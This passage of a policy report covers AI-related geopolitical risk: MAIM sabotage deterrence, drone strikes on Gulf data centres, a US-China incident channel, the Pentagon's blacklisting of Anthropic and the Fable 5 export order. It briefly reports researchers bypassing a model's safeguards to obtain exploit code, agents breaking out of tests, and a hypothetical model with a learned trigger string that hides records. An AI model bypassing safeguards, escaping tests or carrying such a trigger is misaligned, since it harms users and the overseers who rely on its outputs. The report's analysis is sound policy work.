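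In those wars, though, governments could usually see armies gathering and count ships in port. They would have no similar way to observe whether a rival knew of a hidden flaw, so a false intelligence report might raise q sharply even if nothing had actually changed. This is a reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show that the risk has grown.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Some strategists think the threat of early action could keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes such a deterrent, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It uses "superintelligence" in the older sense of AI that far surpasses people.

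They argue that a state that built such an AI alone might dominate every other state, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals therefore could not accept the attempt and would sabotage it. From this they conclude that no major power should make a bid for dominance, because each knows its rivals would respond this way. They think the situation already looks something like this, and want governments to make it explicit and stable.

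They describe increasingly severe steps a rival could take. It would begin with spying, then secretly interfere with training, perhaps by corrupting data or damaging chips. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the building. To make the last step less deadly, they suggest building large AI data centres far from cities. They also favour stating clearly which actions would bring which response, and some form of inspection to show that a project is not a bid for dominance.

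AI vulnerabilities would be an important way to carry out threatened sabotage at the lower steps of escalation. This gives governments an awkward incentive to leave weaknesses in their own AI developers' systems, because repairing them makes sabotage harder. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar trade in 1972, when they limited missile defences so that each remained open to retaliation. AI companies would have much more trouble accepting it, since any weakness left open to a foreign government may also be open to criminals.

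In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr questioned the comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to attack to stop a rival from developing an AI system. The rival may see that attack as the start of a war. Sabotage also probably wouldn't work for long, because a developer can keep copies of a model's weights in several places and move training elsewhere.

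Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argued that governments may not be able to tell when a rival is close to building superintelligence. Satellites can find a large data centre, but a better training method may not require any new construction for them to detect. A government could miss the warning signs and act too late, or misread them and attack an ordinary commercial project.

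Defenders of the idea can reply that nuclear deterrence also worked with blurry red lines, and that even a small chance of sabotage might discourage a reckless project. That may be true of a single dramatic bid for dominance, but it's harder to apply when several companies release slightly better models every few months and no release is clearly the one to stop. If two governments disagree about which release crosses the line, one may sabotage the other's project in the belief that it is enforcing a shared rule, and the other may believe it is under attack.

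### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Early on 1 March 2026, as the American and Israeli campaign against Iran was beginning, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third drone landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. According to the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, this was the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider.

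Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* describes structural damage, power loss, and water damage from fire-suppression systems. Amazon divides each cloud region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The strikes stopped two of the three zones in the UAE region. The design had assumed an accident at one site rather than a coordinated attack on several.

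Computing, storage and database services failed across the region. The ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, two payments firms and the data company Snowflake reported disruption, as did Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank. Amazon advised customers to restore their systems from copies in other regions.

Customers without such copies may have lost their data for good. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reported permanent losses in both countries in September. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the damaged sites were still offline that month. Iran also claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026), so the damage reported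 in September may not all date from March.

It was unclear at first whether Iran had aimed at Amazon. Iran's Revolutionary Guard then said it had chosen the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted American military work there. Amazon declined to comment. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said that more sensitive American government work stays in facilities inside the United States, but that contractors' data and other non-operational data at the damaged sites might have been affected. Iran justified the strikes more broadly as retaliation, and its state broadcaster, Press TV, still described them that way in September in *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026).

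Under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The attacker must still weigh that advantage against the expected harm to civilians. If Iran's claim about Bahrain was true, Iran had part of a legal argument for striking that site. The claim wouldn't by itself justify the direct hits in the UAE, and banks and payment companies were among the foreseeable victims.

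The case is weaker evidence that AI facilities could *start* a crisis. Iran attacked cloud data centres that do much more than run AI, and it did so after fighting had begun. No flaw in an AI model was involved. The strikes do show that a government at war may regard a commercial data centre as part of its enemy's military, even one in a third country. They also give other governments a reason to ask which militaries use the data centres on their territory.

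### Would the UN norm protect AI?

In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, agreed on 11 norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. One is that a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its use in serving the public. The General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the norms, but they are voluntary and no court enforces them.

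A later group of experts confirmed in 2021 that each state decides which infrastructure it considers critical. The United States could therefore declare AI critical infrastructure and use the norm to object if another state disabled a public AI service. Other governments would be warned by the declaration, but they could still dispute whether a particular model or company counted as critical infrastructure.

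For many attacks the declaration would change little. Tampering with a hospital's AI so that the hospital has to close already counts as damaging critical infrastructure. The norm also leaves large gaps that the declaration can't fill. Iran's drone strikes were not cyber activity, so the laws of war governed them instead. Stealing a model's weights causes no damage, and secretly holding a flaw causes none until someone uses it. An AI system that serves only an army doesn't obviously serve the public.

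A poisoned model is a borderline case here, as it is under the American definition of critical infrastructure. Even if its wrong answers count as impairing the service, the victim would still have to show that another state altered the model intentionally, which is difficult because an attack can look like a malfunction.

Past behaviour gives little reason to expect governments to follow the UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure when they see an important advantage in attacking. On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the norm, hackers cut the electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American and British authorities later attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence, and Russia had helped write the norm. Victims and their allies can still use the norm as a shared basis for accusing an attacker, and it may restrain states that care about their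 reputation.

### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

A direct line between governments could help most in the confusion after an unexplained failure. American and Chinese officials have discussed one since 2023, and the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the idea to a meeting in California that year. When officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. But that November the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

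The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing until spring 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find and exploit software flaws alarmed both governments. On 25 September, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which match closely except that "super intelligence" in the American text is "AI" in the Chinese one.

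In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

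Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that week. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he referred only to "major military actions", which could be a much narrower promise. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included either version. Human involvement is also a low standard, since people reviewed the target list that led to the strike on the school in Minab.

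The officials still have to decide what the channel is for. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Both governments would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that closes a hospital. Such a high threshold would reserve the channel for emergencies, but the first signs of the Hugging Face attack would not have met it.

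The channel will also work better for accidents than for attacks. A government whose company has lost control of an agent has good reason to say so quickly, as long as it believes the other side won't exploit the admission. But one that has attacked on purpose can use the same channel to claim the attack was an accident. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and says both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

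A crisis line also needs someone to answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries already had a line for that purpose. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) therefore want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before a crisis. Trump and Xi are next due to meet in Miami in mid-December.

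## What power does dependence on a few AI suppliers create?

In 2026 the American government twice cut users off from AI models that were working normally. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, and the company complied by switching them off for everyone.

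A government that buys AI depends on the company that supplies it. The company depends on its home government, which can restrict its exports and scare off its customers. An allied country that uses foreign AI depends on both the company and the company's home government.

| Who depends on whom | Who can restrict or stop the service | How quickly | What the dependent party can do |
|---|---|---|---|
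| A government on an AI company | The company, by forbidding some uses, ending the contract or withholding new versions | Within hours if the company hosts the model, over months if the government has its own copy | Buy from a competitor, or use the law to compel supply |
| An AI company on its home government | The government, through export orders and purchasing bans | Within hours | Comply, negotiate or sue |
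| An allied country on a foreign company and its government | Either of them | Within hours for a hosted model | Ask for an exemption, switch supplier or run a model itself |

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. National security customers had their own version, Claude Gov, with looser terms than the public one. The terms allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Those limits existed only in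 the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, and officials asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance the law had never anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

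The Pentagon objected to a company setting limits on the armed forces beyond those in the law. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic told officials in December that they would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. That arrangement would work poorly for a headquarters under missile attack. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more generally, in support of the government, that a supplier that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage.

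That argument is strongest when the military has no substitute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, which suggests that the Pentagon could have bought elsewhere.

### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened otherwise to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is a necessity. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

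Trump announced his ban an hour before the deadline and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude. Hegseth then wrote that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designations, dated 3 March, relied on two laws and covered only Pentagon procurement.

Michael had given the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, he emailed Amodei about draft contract language and said, "I think we are very close here." Judge Lin found it hard to reconcile that email with a real fear of sabotage.

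### What happened to agencies that used Claude

Many civilian agencies cut off Claude within days. The government's personnel office blocked access on 27 February, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's AI. The health department announced that it would disable Claude and, on 2 March, told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", though it would have been better to know those dependencies before the order came.

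The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and American forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran. A military headquarters may have built the model into software from several contractors, which makes it harder to remove than a chatbot that an office uses to draft letters. Trade associations told the court that their members had lost contracts and faced a compliance crisis because they had used Claude to help produce parts of what they sold. But one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration, so Claude was replaceable for at least some uses.

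Lin suspended the ban on 26 March. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, press reports in the court record indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. White House officials also discussed working with the company. The government was much less willing to do without Anthropic when the company had something few competitors could offer.

Anthropic had told the court that the full ban could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. It still went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Lin's injunction had limited the damage by then, so the valuation doesn't show how well a company could withstand the full ban. A smaller supplier that sold mainly to the military might not have survived long enough to win in court.

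### Why two courts reached opposite results

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March. In California, Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and hadn't given it a fair chance to respond first. She also held that Anthropic wasn't covered by the law at issue in her case, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings people can't inspect.

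The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to pause the other designation and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September, as reported in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority held that a supplier could pose such a risk without malice. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because contract talks failed, whereas Lin had concluded that the Pentagon was retaliating against speech.

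Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) identifies two pieces of evidence behind the ruling. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential military operation would breach its terms. Both sound less alarming in Lin's order. The researchers, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The second episode appears to be one in which an unnamed executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

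The evidence looks thin for such a severe measure. But the D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable, and it gave him extra latitude on national security. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 law did require malice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the question of whether the majority's reasoning would also cover a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a government department for not paying its bill.

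The Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic from its contracts, but Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban. A defence contractor does not have to remove Claude until a contracting officer directs it to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

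That same day Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are broader than the two described in Lin's order, though Michael may have meant the company's standard terms.

### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

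Anthropic could not have disabled the Pentagon's copy of Claude in the middle of a battle. Judge Lin had unrebutted evidence that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is installed on Pentagon systems. The installed model stays the same until a newer version completely replaces it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before approving it. The government eventually abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after installation.

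Anthropic does have slower kinds of power. It decides during training which requests a model will tend to refuse, and the Pentagon's tests might miss a refusal that occurs only in unusual circumstances. It can also decline to sell the next version, in which case the Pentagon's copy would keep working but gradually fall behind the models that other countries use. Every AI developer has these powers, so the Pentagon would gain from switching to a competitor only if it trusted the new supplier more or got better contract terms.

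### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the company received an order from the Commerce Department. Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

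The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening, including Americans. The immediate harm was probably modest because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the government had not published its side when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined the order. Officials did have a reason to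 be cautious. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, and a broader bypass of Fable 5's safeguards might have given the public the same abilities.

The order's legal basis is doubtful. It treated remote use of a model as an export, although the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software generally wasn't one. Congress was considering a bill to give the department this power, which suggests the department may not already have had it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

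Anthropic complied, objected publicly and negotiated. It trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised the government expanded early access to future models. On 26 June Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was losing customers every day, and negotiating was much quicker than waiting for a judgment.

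The government can also influence releases without issuing an order. On 26 June another American developer said it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

### What allied governments have done

The Fable 5 order applied to every foreigner, whether from an allied or a rival country. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the model's safeguards before its release, but British users lost access too. American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its partners abroad.

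European governments already had reasons to worry about depending on American technology companies. In March 2025, when the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine, the American satellite company Maxar cut off Ukrainian users' access to images from a US government programme for about a week. Two months later, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after American sanctions. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. The court later decided to move to openDesk, a German open-source office suite.

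Keeping data in Europe only partly protects it from American legal demands. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, can require American companies to hand over data they control even if they store it abroad. A Microsoft executive told the French Senate in June 2025 that he could not guarantee French data would be safe from such a demand, though he said the situation had never arisen. France has therefore encouraged hybrids such as S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales that runs Google's cloud technology. American officials would find it harder to give S3NS orders, but the company still needs Google's software updates.

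Some governments have also supported local models. The French armed forces signed a framework agreement with Mistral, a French developer, in December 2025. Swiss public institutions released the Apertus model in September 2025 and published its weights, training data and methods. South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to compete to build national models.

The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it wanted to raise €20 billion for four "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, and in April it said there could be up to five. Britain has funded its own supercomputers and a unit for domestic AI while also signing cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

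### Do national AI systems solve the problem?

Running a model on its own machines protects a country from a sudden cut-off. If a French ministry had been using such a model on 12 June, it could have kept using it despite the Commerce Department's order. The country doesn't have to train the model itself, because it can download one whose weights a foreign developer has published.

| Arrangement | Could a foreign government stop it within hours? | Main drawback | What the country still imports |
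|---|---|---|---|
| American model hosted by its developer | Yes | Little control over access or changes | Nearly everything |
| Foreign model on domestic machines | No | Harder to check for hidden behaviour, and new versions may stop | Model, chips and much of the software |
| Model trained at home | No | High cost and often weaker results | Chips and much of the software |

Training a competitive model is expensive. The chips for one European gigafactory would cost about $3 billion at roughly $30,000 each, excluding buildings, electricity and staff. Smaller projects are cheaper but produce weaker models. The largest version of Apertus performed about as well on general language tests as a Meta model from more than a year earlier. That may be enough to summarise letters in several languages, but a cyber defence team that lost access to Mythos 5 could not have used Apertus to find the same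 software flaws.

Much of that money would also go to American chip designers. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer, Britain's Isambard-AI and the Swiss machine that trained Apertus all use chips from Nvidia, which relies on factories in Taiwan to make them. The US government has considered using this dependence. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have put limits on advanced chip exports to 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

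A chip embargo works slowly, though, because chips already in a data centre keep running. The country would struggle to expand or replace them over several years, but it would not lose its AI at once. Europe also has some bargaining power, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but using that power would hurt European industry too.

A national model may also contain foreign parts. South Korea dropped the technology company Naver from its competition in January 2026 because Naver's entry used a component from Qwen, a family of Chinese models. Even a model trained entirely domestically usually depends on the same software libraries as other models.

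National systems therefore make the most sense for work that must continue during a dispute and that a weaker model can do, such as routine translation or searching government records. For tasks that only the strongest models can do, a government that wants to avoid depending on Washington may have to accept worse results or pay for years of catching up.

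## Who is responsible for the risk, and where do their interests conflict?

No American official or company has overall responsibility for a flaw in an AI model that many organisations use. The developer can repair the model but may not know everyone who uses it. These organisations can't look inside the model, and each government agency has authority over only some of them.

### What each party knows, can compel and wants

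The Commerce Department has two separate roles. Its export control office can restrict who uses a model, and such a restriction led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 in June. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) develops tests and runs them on models when developers agree, but can't order a developer to do anything.

| Party | What it knows | Whom it can compel | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
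| AI developers | Training methods, test results and known failures | Customers, through contracts and changes to hosted models | Sales, a lead over competitors, few lawsuits |
| Cloud companies | Which services run where, and when they fail | Customers, through contracts | More demand for computing; some also sell AI |
| Infrastructure operators | Their own equipment and what its failure would do | Suppliers, as far as contracts allow | Reliable service, low costs, legal protection |
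| CISA | Flaws in civilian agencies, and whatever companies report | Civilian federal agencies | Quick repairs across all sectors |
| NSA | Foreign attackers' methods, and some flaws nobody else knows | Some operators of national security systems | Secure American systems and access to foreign ones |
| CAISI | Results of voluntary tests | Nobody | Common tests and standards |
| Treasury and financial regulators | Banks' risks and main suppliers | Banks, and some suppliers in part | A stable financial system |
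| Defence departments | How their forces use AI | Their own staff, and suppliers through contracts | Capable models that no supplier can switch off |
| Legislatures | What witnesses and documents reveal, often after the event | Witnesses, and anyone once a law passes | Safety and jobs for their voters, and political credit |
| Britain's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre | Results of voluntary model tests, and intelligence on attackers | No private company; sector regulators give the orders | Early warning and secure British systems |
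| The EU's AI Office | Developers' documents and its own evaluations | Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU | Compliance with the AI Act |

Public bodies generally lack power over AI developers, and the EU's AI Office is the main exception. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them. But the AI Act doesn't cover AI used only for military or national security purposes, so the office could do little about a flaw in a system used only by a European army.

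### One flaw, three users

Suppose a model has learned to treat any record containing a certain string of characters as routine. A bank uses it to screen payments for fraud, an electricity company uses it to rank maintenance warnings, and an intelligence agency uses its own copy to pick out reports worth reading. The bank and the electricity company bought their tools from different vendors and don't know that they share a model.

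On Monday a fraud analyst at the bank notices that several stolen payments carried the same odd reference code and that the tool flagged none of them. The bank blocks the code and complains to its vendor. If the losses are serious, it also tells its regulator, which could make the bank stop using the tool but has no authority over the electricity company.

The vendor spends two days searching its own software for the fault. On Thursday the developer confirms that it is in the model and adds a filter to the version it hosts, which protects the bank and the electricity company at once. The developer knows which vendors buy its model but not all of their customers, so the electricity company may never hear about the flaw. Its tool now works properly, but nobody looks for the warnings it buried over the past few months, and one of them may concern a transformer that is about to fail.

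The intelligence agency's isolated copy keeps the flaw until the developer supplies a new version and the agency tests it. Until then, the agency's head or the Director of National Intelligence, who has legal authority over the security of intelligence systems, could order staff to stop using the flawed copy.

CISA could order civilian federal agencies to stop using the model, but it could only advise the bank and the electricity company. The Energy Secretary can give emergency orders to grid companies if the President declares a grid security emergency, but a suspicious payment code would hardly justify declaring one. No American agency has a clear general power to make the developer repair the model. In the EU, the AI Office could require changes or restrict the model's sale.

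Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws that opened in July, might offer the best chance of connecting the three cases. According to the White House (2026), it already receives reports from many sectors. But companies take part voluntarily, and the June order behind it refers to "software vulnerabilities" and patches, so it's unclear whether bad behavior that a model learned in training would count.

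The outcome also depends on who finds the flaw first. If the intelligence agency had found it, officials might have classified it, and the bank would have gone on losing money.

### Can the NSA defend systems it also wants to break into?

The NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it would have a reason to keep a flaw in an AI model secret if a foreign government's bank also used that model.

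President Trump's June order gave the NSA a larger part in overseeing new models. The order, reproduced in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the agency's director responsible for deciding which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order provides for limits on how officials use that access, but a month with a model that finds unknown flaws in other people's software would be useful to the NSA's hackers as well as its defenders.

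The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also from June, directs the NSA and other agencies to help willing developers protect their models, including through joint practice attacks. A developer that accepts gets expert help against foreign spies, but it also reveals its model's weaknesses to an intelligence agency. Its foreign customers may object to that.

Some argue that one agency should handle both spying and defense because people who break into systems know what to look for when defending them. In 2013 a presidential review group nevertheless recommended moving the NSA's defensive work to a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its spying and defensive directorates in 2016, then created a new cybersecurity directorate in 2019. Britain also combines the two, with its National Cyber Security Centre inside the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Germany's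 Federal Office for Information Security is a civilian body outside the intelligence services, which probably makes it easier for companies to trust, though it may learn less about attackers' plans.

### Why developers may spend too little on preventing flaws

A developer's customers, and the people those customers serve, can lose far more from a flaw than the developer does. Contracts can limit how much of that loss the developer has to pay for. In a case involving ordinary software, Delta Air Lines put its losses from CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyer said the contract capped the company's liability at less than $10 million. In 2025, a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue a gross negligence claim, so the cap may not hold. Many AI companies' standard terms contain similar liability caps.

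An invented example shows how this can discourage safety work. Suppose $10 million of extra testing would cut the chance of a serious flaw from 10% to 5%, and the flaw would cause $1 billion in total losses. The testing would save an expected $50 million (5% of $1 billion), so it is worth doing. But if only $40 million of the losses would fall on the developer, the testing would save the developer an expected $2 million, and a company that considered only its own costs would not pay for it.

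Developers have other reasons to be careful, since they lose customers if people stop trusting their products. They told the American government about the cryptography discoveries before the public knew of them, but their record on disclosure is mixed. The Singapore broadcaster CNA reports that OpenAI and other companies often waited weeks or months to reveal that their agents had broken out of tests, in some cases until after independent researchers had found out. Some delay is reasonable, because an early announcement may be wrong or may help attackers.

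Cloud companies are well placed to check developers' work, but some have a stake in the result. Amazon rents out computing power, develops its own models and is a large investor in Anthropic. When Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Amazon could lose as an investor and gain as a competitor. Nothing suggests that these interests influenced the researchers, but a regulator would want to repeat such a test before relying on it.

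### The operators' own alliance

A utility can't inspect an AI model that its vendor rents from a developer the way it can open up a faulty electrical transformer. Its engineers would learn little even from a copy of the model's weights. The utility can ask for test results and a contractual promise to report flaws, but a small water company has little bargaining power against a large supplier.

The operators have begun to share information. T&D World's *Cross-Industry Response* reports that the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure has grown from nine founding members to nearly 50 companies in six sectors and is paying more attention to AI. Its members include the electricity companies Duke Energy, NextEra Energy, Consolidated Edison and Southern Company. The alliance aims to identify its members' shared weaknesses and to understand how their sectors depend on one another. In the hypothetical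 case, a bank and an electricity company that belonged to the alliance might have learned from each other that they used the same model.

They would first have to know which model their vendors used, and the alliance can't force vendors to tell them. Most of the utilities named as members are also very large. The June order singled out rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities for help with security tools, and an alliance of big companies may not represent their interests.

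Operators' interests don't always match the public's either. A company that finds a flaw in its own systems may keep quiet for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity, even when a warning would help others. A utility may save money by replacing inspectors with AI, but much of the cost of a power cut falls on shops, factories and households.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal work on AI. It reports to him and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is its chair. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes three committees, each under one of his deputies:

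- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, leads on reporting and response.
- Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, leads on critical infrastructure.
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, leads on law enforcement and responsibility.

The members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to a Wall Street Journal account of the charter, cited in the Hindustan Times article *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Officials told the Journal that industry would remain the main manager of AI risks.

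The group adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day term that ends about 12 February 2027. It must give Trump a report on AI's risks and opportunities. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the group also asked the President's science advisers to assess cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and control of AI models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, leads that study.

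At its 12 November meeting, the Force discussed how to encourage operators to report AI-powered attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA. Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. On 3 December, officials met the six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by the end of January.

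The Force's structure also creates conflicts. It wants developers to warn the government early about hacks and failures, and its leaders told them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But Michael, who is building the reporting system, also wrote the memorandum that justified blacklisting Anthropic. The company would have to report its failures early to an official who could cite them in the dispute over the blacklisting. Other developers have to consider that Ferguson, who leads the Force's enforcement work, runs an agency that could act against them.

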